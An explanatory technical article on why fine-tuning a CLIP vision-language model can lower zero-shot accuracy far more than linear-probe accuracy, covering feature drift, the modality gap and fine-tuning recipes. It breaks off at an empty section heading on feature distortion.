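# Why zero-shot accuracy and linear-probe accuracy can diverge after fine-tuning a vision-language model

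## Two ways to test what an image encoder knows

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. It classifies a picture by choosing the written description that fits it best. Researchers commonly judge the image network, or image encoder, by two scores. Zero-shot accuracy is the model's accuracy when it is given only the names of the classes. Linear-probe accuracy is the accuracy of a small classifier trained with labelled images on the encoder's output. For an unmodified CLIP model, the two scores tend to be correlated across datasets. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset, can break that correlation.

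In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image encoder of a CLIP model on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten landscape categories. They then tested it on RESISC45, a separate set of remote-sensing scenes in 45 classes. Zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45 fell by 28.44 points, while linear-probe accuracy fell by only 2.16 points, from 91.86% to 89.7%. Both scores came from the same encoder and test images, but zero-shot accuracy suggests that fine-tuning did far more harm than the probe does, which suggests almost none on these scenes.

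### Classifying with text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. These output vectors are embeddings, and the space they lie in is the shared space. ("Features" is a wider word, for any vector inside the image encoder.)

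Training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Each step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(zᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ]

where zᵢ is the image's embedding, tᵢ is the embedding of its own caption, and the sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a number that controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. A mirror-image term scores each caption against all the images. The loss is low when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the others, and that property is image-text alignment (the phrase has no connection with aligning AI systems with human values). No term in the loss compares one image with another. If pictures of the same class end up close together,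 that is a by-product of their having similar captions.

Zero-shot classification reuses this arrangement. The user writes a short description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns the description of class k into an embedding tₖ. An image with embedding z then goes to the class

argmaxₖ tₖ·z

that is, the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's own. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) gives the fuller version, which divides the similarities by τ and converts them into probabilities. That step changes the model's stated confidence and leaves the winning class as it was.

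The winning label's similarity to the image can be only slightly higher than the runner-up's. In the example that accompanies OpenAI's CLIP code, the model gives a picture of a snake a 65.31% probability of being a snake and 12.29% of being a turtle. The code multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so these two probabilities correspond to a difference of only about 0.017 in cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

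### The linear probe

A linear probe takes its classes from labelled images. Researchers run each training image through the encoder, store the resulting vector, and leave the encoder's weights alone (the encoder is "frozen"). They then fit logistic regression to the stored vectors. This gives every class a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ, and a new image with feature vector x goes to the class

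argmaxₖ (wₖ·x + bₖ)

A linear probe with x = z, wₖ = tₖ and bₖ = 0 is the zero-shot classifier. Mukhoti and colleagues start a probe's weights at the text embeddings, so the probe is the zero-shot classifier until training begins. Radford and colleagues likewise describe zero-shot CLIP as logistic regression whose weights come from the text encoder.

Both scores come from linear classifiers on the same encoder, which divide the feature space with flat boundaries. Anything that turns features into a class decision is called a readout, so a set of text embeddings and a trained probe are both readouts. Classes are linearly separable when some set of flat boundaries can separate them. A high probe score means that such boundaries exist and that training found them. A high zero-shot score requires more, because the specific boundaries supplied by the text encoder must separate the classes well.

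A probe could learn the text classifier itself, so with plenty of training data it should do at least as well. Radford and colleagues therefore treat the probe's accuracy as a rough upper bound on zero-shot accuracy. Across their datasets, the two scores had a correlation of 0.82, and zero-shot accuracy was mostly 10 to 25 points lower. The bound is rough because a probe trained on few labels can do badly. On average, their probe needed about four labelled images per class to match zero-shot classification.

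Some gap between the scores is therefore normal before fine-tuning, but its growth afterward needs explaining. In the RESISC45 case, the gap widened by 26.28 points.

Zero-shot accuracy also depends on the text encoder at test time, whereas a probe doesn't use the text encoder after pretraining. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) shows the effect of this difference in models trained from scratch, where enlarging the text encoder sometimes lowered zero-shot accuracy but did not lower average probe accuracy over 31 datasets.

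### Which layer each score uses

The image encoder in the RESISC45 case is ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its last step is a linear projection that multiplies a feature vector h of 768 numbers by a matrix W to get a vector of 512 numbers in the space shared with text. A linear probe can use either vector, but zero-shot classification has to use the projected one, scaled to length 1, because images and texts have comparable coordinates only in the shared space.

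Researchers attach the probe at different points. For CLIP's vision transformers, Radford and colleagues trained their probes on the features before the projection, so their published zero-shot and probe scores come from slightly different layers. The example probe in OpenAI's code uses the vector after the projection, which the zero-shot example compares with text, but doesn't scale it to length 1. Mukhoti and colleagues also attach their probe after the projection.

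A linear probe placed before the projection can still represent the text classifier, because tₖ·(Wh) equals (Wᵀtₖ)·h and scaling the embedding to length 1 does not change which class scores highest. The probe can also use at least 256 directions that the projection discards when it reduces 768 dimensions to 512. This could inflate the gap between probe and zero-shot accuracy in some published comparisons, but it cannot explain the gap on RESISC45, where both scores use the projected embedding.

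### What fine-tuning changes, and where to measure it

Pretrained CLIP performs poorly on some specialised images, and the usual remedy is to fine-tune it on a dataset of such images, called the target dataset. Researchers then test the model on a held-out dataset, which was not used in fine-tuning, to see what it has kept of its earlier abilities. In the opening case, EuroSAT is the target dataset and RESISC45 is the held-out dataset.

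The recipe in that case updates the image encoder together with a classifier for the target classes and leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the descriptions of the 45 RESISC45 classes produce the same text embeddings as before fine-tuning. Other recipes also change the text encoder. For example, *Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning via Simple Parameter-Efficient Modification* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a small set of parameters in both encoders.

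There are practical reasons to keep the text encoder frozen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* that CLIP's image encoder is now the standard visual component of larger models such as LLaVA, which passes image features to a language model. Developers would like to swap in a better image encoder without retraining everything attached to it, and freezing the text encoder helps keep the new image encoder in the original space shared by images and text.

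In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, zero-shot accuracy fell while probe accuracy barely changed. They trained the image encoder only to reproduce the pattern of similarities between images in DINOv2, a model trained without text. Average zero-shot accuracy dropped from 61.82% to 56.64%. Average probe accuracy went from 44.70% to 44.42%, a smaller change than the variation between repeated runs of their main method. This comparison is looser than the RESISC45 one because the zero-shot average covers twelve datasets and the probe average covers five, with only ImageNet in both. It still points the same way, and the training objective here did not involve classes.

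Retention is the share of the pretrained model's accuracy on a held-out dataset that remains after fine-tuning. On RESISC45, the probe's retention is 89.7/91.86, or 97.6%. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 28.44 points, so its retention is 1 − 28.44/a, where a is the accuracy before fine-tuning in per cent. That is less than 72% even if a was 100, and lower if a was smaller. Retention doesn't correct for guessing, which matters little with 45 classes but rather more with ten. Mukhoti and colleagues instead report differences in percentage points, and write the probe's difference as ΔLP.

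Their results with the same recipe show how many forms the relation between the two scores can take:

| Target dataset | Tested on | Change in zero-shot accuracy (points) | Change in probe accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | EuroSAT | +52.37 | +3.20 |
| EuroSAT | RESISC45 | −28.44 | −2.16 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) | −46.16 | −24.14 |
| SVHN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | +38.35 | 0.00 |

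Fine-tuning can damage the features more than the RESISC45 result suggests. After fine-tuning on house numbers, probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls by 24 points, so the damage there goes well beyond a mismatch with the text. In the MNIST row, zero-shot accuracy rises steeply while probe accuracy stays the same, but the probe was already near 99% and had little room to improve. These figures come from one fine-tuning run per recipe and target dataset, so a two-point change in probe accuracy could be partly noise. A 28-point change in zero-shot accuracy is much too large to be explained that way.

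The term "linear probing" also refers to a low-compute way of adapting a pretrained model, which trains a linear classifier on the target dataset and uses it with the frozen encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues compare this method with full fine-tuning. On SVHN, it reaches 65.47% accuracy, while full fine-tuning reaches 97.3%. It cannot cause forgetting in the encoder, because the encoder never changes. When the probe serves as a test, by contrast, the encoder has already been fine-tuned, and the classifier is trained on labels from the held-out dataset and used only to produce a score.

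The labels used to train the probe are a large part of the disagreement over what the scores mean. After fine-tuning is finished, the probe learns from RESISC45's 18,900 labeled training images, about 420 per class, while the zero-shot classifier uses only the 45 class names.

### Three views of the gap

Mukhoti and colleagues hold that the model can still recognise classes that remain linearly separable, so the probe measures retained knowledge and the additional fall in zero-shot accuracy reflects a loss of fit with the text encoder. A contrary view is that matching images to words is part of what the model learned in pretraining, so a model that can no longer do this has lost a real capability, whatever a probe can recover. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, for example, refers to "image-text alignment knowledge". Another objection is that a probe trained on hundreds of labelled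 images per class may be learning the classes afresh from whatever features are left, in which case a high score overstates what the encoder has kept.

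## Why a fixed text classifier can fail where a retrained one succeeds

Feature drift is the change in an image's features between the pretrained and the fine-tuned encoder. The text classifier applies its old boundaries to the drifted features, but a linear probe gets new boundaries because researchers train it after fine-tuning. Some kinds of drift can therefore greatly reduce zero-shot accuracy without reducing the probe's accuracy. The simplest kind moves every embedding by the same rule.

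### Drift that a probe can undo

Suppose fine-tuning applies an affine map to the embeddings, turning each embedding z into Az + b, where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Multiplying by A can rotate, stretch or skew the set of embeddings, and adding b shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose also that A is invertible, so different embeddings stay different.

Take any probe that worked on the old embeddings, with weights wₖ and a constant cₖ for each class k. (The letter b now stands for the shift.) A new probe can match it exactly on the drifted embeddings by using

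w′ₖ = A⁻ᵀwₖ and c′ₖ = cₖ − w′ₖ·b

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Substituting these values gives

w′ₖ·(Az + b) + c′ₖ = wₖ·z + cₖ

The matrix cancels and the new constant offsets the shift, so every image gets the same score for every class as before, and therefore the same label. Classes that were linearly separable remain so. The same argument applies in reverse, from the new embeddings to the old, so the best accuracy any linear classifier can reach is the same on both.

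*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same cancellation inside a network. Multiplying a layer's output by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. Some researchers conclude that features which differ only by such a map are equivalent. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, presents both this view and Kornblith and colleagues' objections to it. The cancellation requires the next layer to change as well. In zero-shot classification, the text embeddings serve as that layer, and they stay fixed when the text encoder is frozen.

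What happens to the text classifier depends on its margins. The margin between classes i and j is the score for i minus the score for j. Drift changes it from (tᵢ − tⱼ)·z to

(tᵢ − tⱼ)·(Az + b)

and the new value can have either sign, whatever the old one was. If A simply reverses every vector and b is zero, every margin changes sign. With two classes, a perfect text classifier would then be wrong about every image, while a probe would only have to reverse its weights. Scaling the drifted embedding to length 1 doesn't help, since it never changes which class scores highest.

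The formula also implies that the text classifier's decisions depend only on differences between text embeddings. RESISC45 has 45 scene classes, which give at most 44 independent differences, so zero-shot classification uses at most 44 of the shared space's 512 dimensions. If fine-tuning moves the information that separates the classes into the remaining dimensions, a linear probe can still use it, but the text classifier can't.

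### A rotation in two dimensions

Let the text embedding for "cat" be (1, 0) and for "dog" be (0, 1). All the cat images lie at (0.8, 0.6), which is 36.9° from the horizontal axis, and all the dog images lie at (0.6, 0.8), which is 53.1° from it. The boundary between the two classes is the line at 45°. Cats fall below it and dogs above it, so zero-shot accuracy is 100%.

Now rotate every image by −20°:

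| | Cat images | Dog images |
|---|---|---|
| Angle before | 36.9° | 53.1° |
| Angle after | 16.9° | 33.1° |
| Score for "cat" after | 0.957 | 0.837 |
| Score for "dog" after | 0.290 | 0.547 |

Both groups are now below 45°, so the text classifier labels every image "cat". With equal numbers of the two animals, its accuracy falls to 50%. A probe trained on the rotated images can place its boundary at 25°, halfway between the groups, and still get 100%. The formula for w′ₖ gives the same boundary, because A⁻ᵀ equals A for a rotation, so the new weights are the old ones turned by −20°.

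The cats and dogs are still about 16° apart, so comparing the images with one another would reveal no damage. But the text classifier now mislabels the dogs by a wide margin. A dog image used to score 0.2 higher for "dog" than for "cat", and it now scores 0.29 higher for "cat". A turn of just over 8° would have been enough to get the dogs labelled as cats. Mukhoti and colleagues explain why they prefer the probe by illustrating a similar case, in which the text classifier no longer separates the classes after fine-tuning but a retrained boundary does.

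Margins in a real CLIP model can be far smaller than 0.2. For the snake picture in OpenAI's example, the correct label led by only about 0.017 in cosine similarity. Suppose the text embeddings for "snake" and "turtle" had a cosine similarity of 0.8. Moving the image embedding by about 0.027, or roughly 1.5° on the unit sphere, would then change the answer if the move were in the direction from the "snake" text embedding to the "turtle" one. The direction of the drift can matter more than its size, because a random step in 512 dimensions has only a small component along any given line and would typically have to be more than twenty times as long to change the answer.

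### A constant shift and the modality gap

If A is the identity, every image embedding shifts by the same vector b. The score for class k then changes by tₖ·b, which is the same for every image but differs between classes. Classes whose text embeddings point along b score higher on every image, so the text classifier now picks them for some images where another class used to score slightly higher. A retrained probe can correct for this by changing only its bias terms.

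Most of the evidence on such shifts comes from attempts to close CLIP's modality gap, the separation between the regions of the shared space that hold images and texts. The gap is large, with an average angle of about 78° between an image and its own caption in a pretrained CLIP model (Eslami and de Melo, 2024, *Mitigate the Gap*). *Mind the Gap* (2022) shifted the two groups of embeddings by a fixed vector and found that changing the gap this way could improve performance on several tasks.

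Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* that a larger shift can do a lot of harm. They computed the gap vector g, the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. They then subtracted αg from every image embedding and added αg to every text embedding, so that the two averages coincide at α = 0.5 (before the embeddings are rescaled to length 1). When the new score is multiplied out, the only new term that differs between classes is −αg·tₖ, where tₖ is the original text embedding for class k. Moving the images alone would add the same term, so the result is also relevant to fine-tuning with a frozen text encoder. The formula is only approximate for their experiments, which rescale the shifted texts as well as the images.

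Sato and colleagues tested a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on ten datasets. Small corrections helped, and the best setting fixed 3,487 wrong answers while making 1,556 right answers wrong. At α = 0.5, however, mean accuracy was 15.1 points lower than with no correction. At the least accurate setting, 33,804 right answers became wrong, and on average five classes per dataset received 67.2% of these errors. The researchers call this concentration prediction-level hubness.

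Three further tests link the concentration to the class bonus. First, the size of −g·tₖ largely predicted which classes would attract the errors, with an average rank correlation of 0.78. Second, when Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonus from the scores at α = 0.5, predictions spread out again on all ten datasets, and accuracy partly recovered in most cases. Third, they centred the embeddings by subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts, which removed the effect almost completely. Centring reduced the variation in accuracy over the range of α from an average of 18.5 points to at most 0.7 points on any dataset. Using a bigger model helped only partly, as ViT-L/14 still lost 10.5 points at α = 0.5.

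Sato and colleagues imposed the shift by hand on an encoder they did not train, so their experiment shows what a shift does but not how often fine-tuning produces one. Narrowing the gap need not reduce accuracy. CLIPRefine, a method that narrows it through further training, kept or improved accuracy in tests. Eslami and de Melo trained models from scratch with a narrower gap, and their full method raised zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.1% to 36.5% and probe accuracy from 62.6% to 67.4%.

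A simpler version of their method, in which the two encoders share most of their weights, raised the average similarity between CIFAR-10 images and their matching texts from 0.40 to 0.54, but zero-shot accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.9%. Linear-probe accuracy stayed at 85%. An image can move closer to the right text and still be misclassified if it ends up even closer to a wrong one.

Concentrated predictions also appear after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on half the classes in each of eight datasets and then tested it on all the classes. Accuracy on the classes absent from training fell from 57.4% to 39.1%. The model could still tell the absent classes apart when choosing only among them, but it scored the trained classes too high. Adding one constant to the scores of all the absent classes raised their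 accuracy to 62.8%, higher than before fine-tuning. This lowered accuracy on the trained classes from 86.4% to 75.6% but raised accuracy over all classes from 62.8% to 69.3%.

That constant is a best case, because Mai and colleagues chose it using the test data. They also initialized the final classifier from the text embeddings and trained it along with the encoder. Some of the bias may therefore lie in the classifier's weights, which could not happen if a frozen text encoder supplied those weights. Even so, as in the shift experiment, a bias between classes hides distinctions that the model still makes.

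### Drift in the final projection

If fine-tuning changes only W, the projection matrix at the end of the image encoder, every feature vector h that enters W stays the same. A probe trained on h with the same procedure will therefore have the same accuracy as before, even if the new W makes zero-shot classification useless.

*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) introduces a method of this type, called ProLIP, which trains the projection against frozen text embeddings and penalizes moving far from the original matrix. Because h never changes, ProLIP can compute the features once and store them, and training then takes about two seconds. One test used four training images per ImageNet class and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose from 60.35% to 62.55%, but the average over eleven datasets, including ImageNet, fell from 58.88% to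 58.36%. The average over the ten datasets not used for training fell by about 0.8 points. This loss is small, as expected given the penalty on large changes, but a probe on h would not have detected it.

Changing the projection can raise or lower the accuracy of a probe that reads the embedding after it. The old matrix discarded some directions of h, and the new one may discard different ones, so the new embedding can gain some information about h and lose some. In that case, no rule of the form Az + b maps one embedding to the other, even though only a single linear layer has changed.

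Mukhoti and colleagues' probe could detect a change of this sort because it uses the embedding. The probe that Radford and colleagues used takes h as its input, so its accuracy on a fine-tuned vision transformer could stay the same even if the last layer were severely damaged.

### Collapse

When A is not invertible, it flattens at least one direction completely. Images that differed only along that direction become identical, and no readout can tell them apart. How much accuracy this costs depends on whether the classes needed the lost direction. In the cat and dog example, one can flatten the original images onto three different lines:

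| Line | Cat images | Dog images | Zero-shot accuracy | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | (0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 50% | 100% |
| 45° line | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | 50% | 50% |
| −45° line | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 100% | 100% |

On the 45° line the two animals coincide, so both scores drop to chance. The −45° line preserves the difference between them, so neither score drops. On the horizontal axis the text classifier labels everything "cat", but a probe can still use the difference between 0.8 and 0.6. If the probe were trained on embeddings scaled to length 1, both groups would sit at (1, 0) and that difference would disappear.

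Some flattening of the embeddings is normal in CLIP even before fine-tuning. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) examined a pretrained ViT-B/32 on photographs and captions from MSCOCO. It found that the image embeddings and the text embeddings each occupy fewer dimensions than the shared space has, and that the two subspaces only partly overlap. Zero-shot classification still works, so unused dimensions do not in themselves indicate damage. The harm comes from losing a direction that separates the classes of interest.

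### Where the algebra stops holding

The invariance argument concerns the best possible linear classifier, whereas a real probe is trained on a finite number of images, usually with an L2 penalty that discourages large weights. Suppose drift shrinks the features along one direction to a tenth of their former size. To draw the same boundary, the probe needs a weight ten times as large in that direction, which makes the penalty on that weight a hundred times as large. Training may therefore produce a worse boundary than the best one available.

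Rotations and shifts avoid this problem. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note that neither affects the accuracy of a linear decoder with an L2 penalty and a constant term, because a rotation preserves the length of the weight vector and the constant term can offset a shift. Stretching and skewing can affect accuracy. Radford and colleagues choose the strength of the penalty on validation data, from a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶. Tuning the penalty this way can compensate when all directions shrink together, but it helps less when only a few do.

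The way a probe is trained can also affect its accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, so stopping early favours those directions. Stopping early would also make the probe's starting point matter, because a probe that starts from the text embeddings, like Mukhoti and colleagues', begins with the zero-shot classifier's errors and needs enough training to correct them.

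More fundamentally, real drift does not follow a single affine map. An image encoder has many nonlinear layers, and fine-tuning can shift different kinds of images in different directions. An invertible affine map would leave the best linear accuracy unchanged, but after fine-tuning on house numbers, probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 24.14 points. Regularization penalties and finite data could explain some of that fall, but hardly all of it. The 2.16-point fall on RESISC45 is much closer to what the affine model predicts.

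However, a small change in probe accuracy does not prove that the drift was affine, because classes can remain separable after irregular movement. With few images, the affine model cannot be refuted. Kornblith and colleagues' first theorem implies that when there are no more images than dimensions, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank set of feature vectors into any other, including one made of random numbers. In CLIP's 512-dimensional space, this would apply to a test with 512 images or fewer. RESISC45 has 18,900 training images, too many for such a map to be guaranteed, so researchers can measure whether real drift in trained models resembles a rotation.

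## How fine-tuning moves image features out of line with the text

Fine-tuning changes an encoder's weights to lower a loss on the target dataset, which moves the features of target images toward those of their texts. The features of held-out images also move, because the same weights process them. A single training step illustrates both changes.

### One step at the embedding

The easiest recipe to analyse uses the frozen text embeddings of the target classes as the classifier. For an image with embedding z, the model gives class k the probability

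pₖ = exp(z·tₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z·tⱼ/τ)

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*, derive its gradient at the embedding, which can be written as

g = (1/τ) Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) tₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves against g. It pulls the embedding toward the correct text with a weight of 1 minus that class's probability, and pushes it away from each wrong text with a weight of pₖ.

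Suppose the model were fine-tuned on the snake picture from OpenAI's example, with the same probabilities. The pull toward "snake" would have a weight of 0.347, and the push away from "turtle" would have a weight of 0.123. The other wrong classes would share the remaining push of 0.224. An image the model already classifies correctly with near certainty gets almost no pull or push.

The weights pₖ − yₖ always add up to zero, so g is a combination of differences between text embeddings. The text embeddings of K classes have at most K − 1 linearly independent differences. EuroSAT has ten classes, so the gradient at the embedding lies in the same subspace of at most nine dimensions for every image, while the shared space has 512.

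Scaling embeddings to length 1 requires a small correction. If u is the vector before scaling, the gradient at u is

(1/|u|) (g − (g·z) z)

The subtracted term removes the part of g that points along the embedding, because the loss does not depend on the length of u. *FoCLIP* (2025) gives the same correction for a different loss on CLIP embeddings. The corrected gradient lies in the space spanned by the nine text differences and z. For each image, z adds one dimension, which differs from image to image.

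### How the step reaches other images

A trainer cannot move an embedding directly, only the weights that produce it. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the embedding of image x, a matrix that records how each of the 512 coordinates responds to a small change in each weight. One step of plain gradient descent on image x, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −ηJ(x)ᵀg(x). The embedding of any other image x′ then moves by

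Δz(x′) ≈ −η J(x′)J(x)ᵀ g(x)

The approximation holds for small steps. The 512 × 512 matrix J(x′)J(x)ᵀ describes how a weight update that changes the features of image x also changes those of image x′, since the same weights produce both.

The step lowers the loss on the training image x by about η|J(x)ᵀg(x)|², which is never negative. For a held-out image x′, the margin between two classes i and j changes by (tᵢ − tⱼ)·Δz(x′), which can have either sign, so the loss on x′ may rise. The matrix can also map g outside the nine-dimensional subspace it started in, so the features of x′ may move in any direction in the shared space.

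The formula becomes much simpler if training changes only the final projection W. With h and h′ as the feature vectors that enter the projection, and leaving out the length correction, it reduces to

Δz(x′) = −η (h·h′) g(x)

The held-out image's features move in the same direction as the training image's, by an amount that depends on how similar the two sets of features are. Training on a EuroSAT picture of a river would move the features of a RESISC45 picture of a stadium toward the text for "river" if the two feature vectors had a positive inner product.

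Pushes from different classes partly cancel over a batch. If h·h′ were about the same for every training image, the remaining push would point toward the texts of classes the model predicts too rarely and away from those it predicts too often. This would correct the model's bias on the target dataset by shifting every image's features, including those of held-out images, to which the correction doesn't apply. Like the constant shifts that Sato and colleagues imposed by hand, it would raise the scores of some held-out classes and lower those of others, regardless of what the image shows.

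Pretraining can correct this drift. If a step moves a stadium picture away from its caption, the loss on that pair rises, and a later step on similar pairs can move it back. EuroSAT has no stadium pictures and no text for "stadium", so fine-tuning on it can pull held-out images away from their texts without raising the loss. Once the model classifies the target images confidently, g shrinks toward zero and the drift slows, but nothing reverses the earlier drift.

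The opening case fits this account, since the same training improved the match with the text on EuroSAT and damaged it on RESISC45.

### Separating images without matching them to text

The loss can also fall because images of different classes move apart. Zhang and colleagues calculated how one training step changes the similarity between two training images, treating the images' embeddings as free to move. The step brings images of the same class together once each image is closer to its own text than to the other texts. They measured the change for images of different classes over 200 small training tasks and found that the step pushed those images apart.

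Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this separation could lower the loss on its own. They fine-tuned CLIP on four specialised datasets, including satellite images, plant diseases and chest X-rays, and saved the model after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They trained each saved model further with an ordinary image classifier that ignored the text, and the text-based loss still fell at every stage of training.

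Zhang and colleagues also added the image-only loss to normal fine-tuning. This raised accuracy with an image-based classifier and lowered accuracy with the text. Replacing the image classifier's weights with the features of randomly chosen images, which discourages separation, had the opposite effect on both. They conclude that learning to separate images is a shortcut that interferes with learning to match them to text.

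These experiments show that zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy can move in opposite directions even when the loss includes the text. They used only a few images per class and measured accuracy on the target classes, so they do not show how much accuracy would drop on a held-out dataset.

### What each recipe keeps aligned

Recipes differ in what they compare the target images with, and therefore in what keeps the image encoder tied to the text:

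| Recipe | What training changes | What the loss compares target images with |
|---|---|---|
| Trained head | Image encoder and a classifier | The classifier's own weights |
| Frozen text head | Image encoder | Fixed text embeddings of the target classes |
| Contrastive fine-tuning (FLYP) | Both encoders | Text embeddings that change during training |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | Small additions to chosen weight matrices | Any of the above |

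The usual way to fine-tune an image model is to attach a linear classifier, or head, and train it along with the encoder. The gradient at the embedding has the same form as before, with the head's weight vectors wₖ in place of the text embeddings. With ten classes, the gradients at any one step still span at most nine dimensions, but the subspace they span can rotate as the head changes. Rotating the embeddings and the head together leaves every score unchanged, so the loss is the same whether or not the embeddings' orientation matches the text.

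In *CLIPood*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue on similar grounds that a newly trained head breaks the connection between images and text. Some practitioners reduce the problem by initializing the head with the text embeddings. Fine-tuning then starts by adjusting the image features relative to those embeddings, although the head's weights can drift away from them later.

Shu and colleagues train only the image encoder and keep the text embeddings as a fixed classifier. They freeze the text encoder because a target dataset has many images but very few distinct texts, and training on so few texts could damage the relations between concepts that the encoder learned in pretraining.

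They fine-tuned on half the classes in each of eleven datasets. Average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 83.9% on those classes and from 74.2% to 74.5% on the other half, the new classes. When the model classified images of new classes, it chose only among the new class names, so a bias toward the trained classes would not have shown up. In a harder test, where it chose among all the class names, accuracy on new classes in the art images of the OfficeHome dataset still rose, from 76.6% to 77.8%.

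The frozen text head may not fully explain the result. Shu and colleagues also average the model's weights over all of training, with extra emphasis on the beginning and end, which keeps the final model closer to the pretrained one. Their loss adds a margin that pushes images further from texts with very different meanings. The new classes also came from the same datasets as the trained ones, which is a milder test than moving from house numbers to everyday objects.

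CoOp learns the wording of the class descriptions as numerical vectors and leaves the image encoder unchanged. In one comparison, its accuracy on new classes was 63.2%, eleven points below unmodified CLIP. Because the image features had not changed, the misalignment came entirely from the text side, and a linear probe on those features could not have detected the loss.

*Finetune like you pretrain*, by Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, proposes a contrastive fine-tuning recipe called FLYP, which continues pretraining. It turns each label into a description such as "a photo of a river" and trains both encoders with CLIP's original contrastive loss. The text features can then move toward the image features, as well as the other way around.

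Full fine-tuning with a trained head reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet but averaged 54.8% on five altered versions of ImageNet, below unmodified CLIP's 58.7%. FLYP reached 82.6% on ImageNet and averaged 60.2% on the altered versions. The head used in full fine-tuning was initialized from the text embeddings, but this did not prevent the drop in accuracy on the altered versions.

Goyal and colleagues also changed one part of FLYP at a time. On iWildCam, a wildlife-camera dataset, freezing the text encoder lowered performance by 2.5 points on the target distribution and 1.3 points on pictures from other cameras. Keeping both encoders trainable but replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy lowered it by 2 points and 0.6 points, respectively. No single change accounted for FLYP's whole benefit, and they leave open the question of what causes it.

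Goyal and colleagues prefer to train the text encoder and Shu and colleagues freeze it, but they address different problems. Goyal and colleagues tested the same classes under new conditions, whereas the argument for freezing concerns classes not named in training. FLYP's loss contains no descriptions of these held-out classes, so it does nothing to keep those texts near their images, and the text encoder can drift because it is also being trained.

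**Low-rank updates.** LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, BA, multiplied by a constant. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) used a rank of 8, so the addition responds to only eight directions in a layer's input. In a layer that takes 768 numbers, the addition doesn't change the output for any input orthogonal to those eight directions.

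LoRA restricts how a training step on one image can change the features of other images, although the changes can still add up over many layers. It usually preserves more zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning, but it has no loss term that keeps image features aligned with the text. Xia's version also trained a head and the final projection.

A trainer can limit this drift by adding a term to the loss that penalises changes in the image features. *ProCLIP* (2025), a method for replacing CLIP's text encoder with a language model, penalises changes in the image embeddings and in the distances between them, measured against a slowly updated copy of the image encoder. The penalty acts directly on the training images and affects other images only through the shared weights. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning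 changes the basis of CLIP's feature space, and that L2 regularisation limits the drift but still allows features to change.

### Step size can matter more than the recipe

Every movement in the step formula is proportional to the learning rate η, so two recipes can give different results simply because their step sizes differ. The widely used optimiser Adam also changes the length and direction of the step, because it divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size.

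*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) shows that this problem can be severe when there are few training images. They fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders on as few as one image per class. Adam's estimates of gradient size were too small, so dividing by them produced very large updates. Adam's first step was 81.6 times as large as that of plain gradient descent on EuroSAT, and 213 times as large on a set of cat and dog breeds.

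When Mrabah and colleagues reduced Adam's learning rate so that its first steps matched those of plain gradient descent, Adam's average final accuracy over six datasets rose from 14.51% to 76.03%. Plain gradient descent reached 74.93%. These are accuracies on the target datasets, so the experiment does not measure forgetting. It does suggest that some reported failures of full fine-tuning may come from steps that were far too large rather than from full fine-tuning itself.

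### The feature-distortion theory

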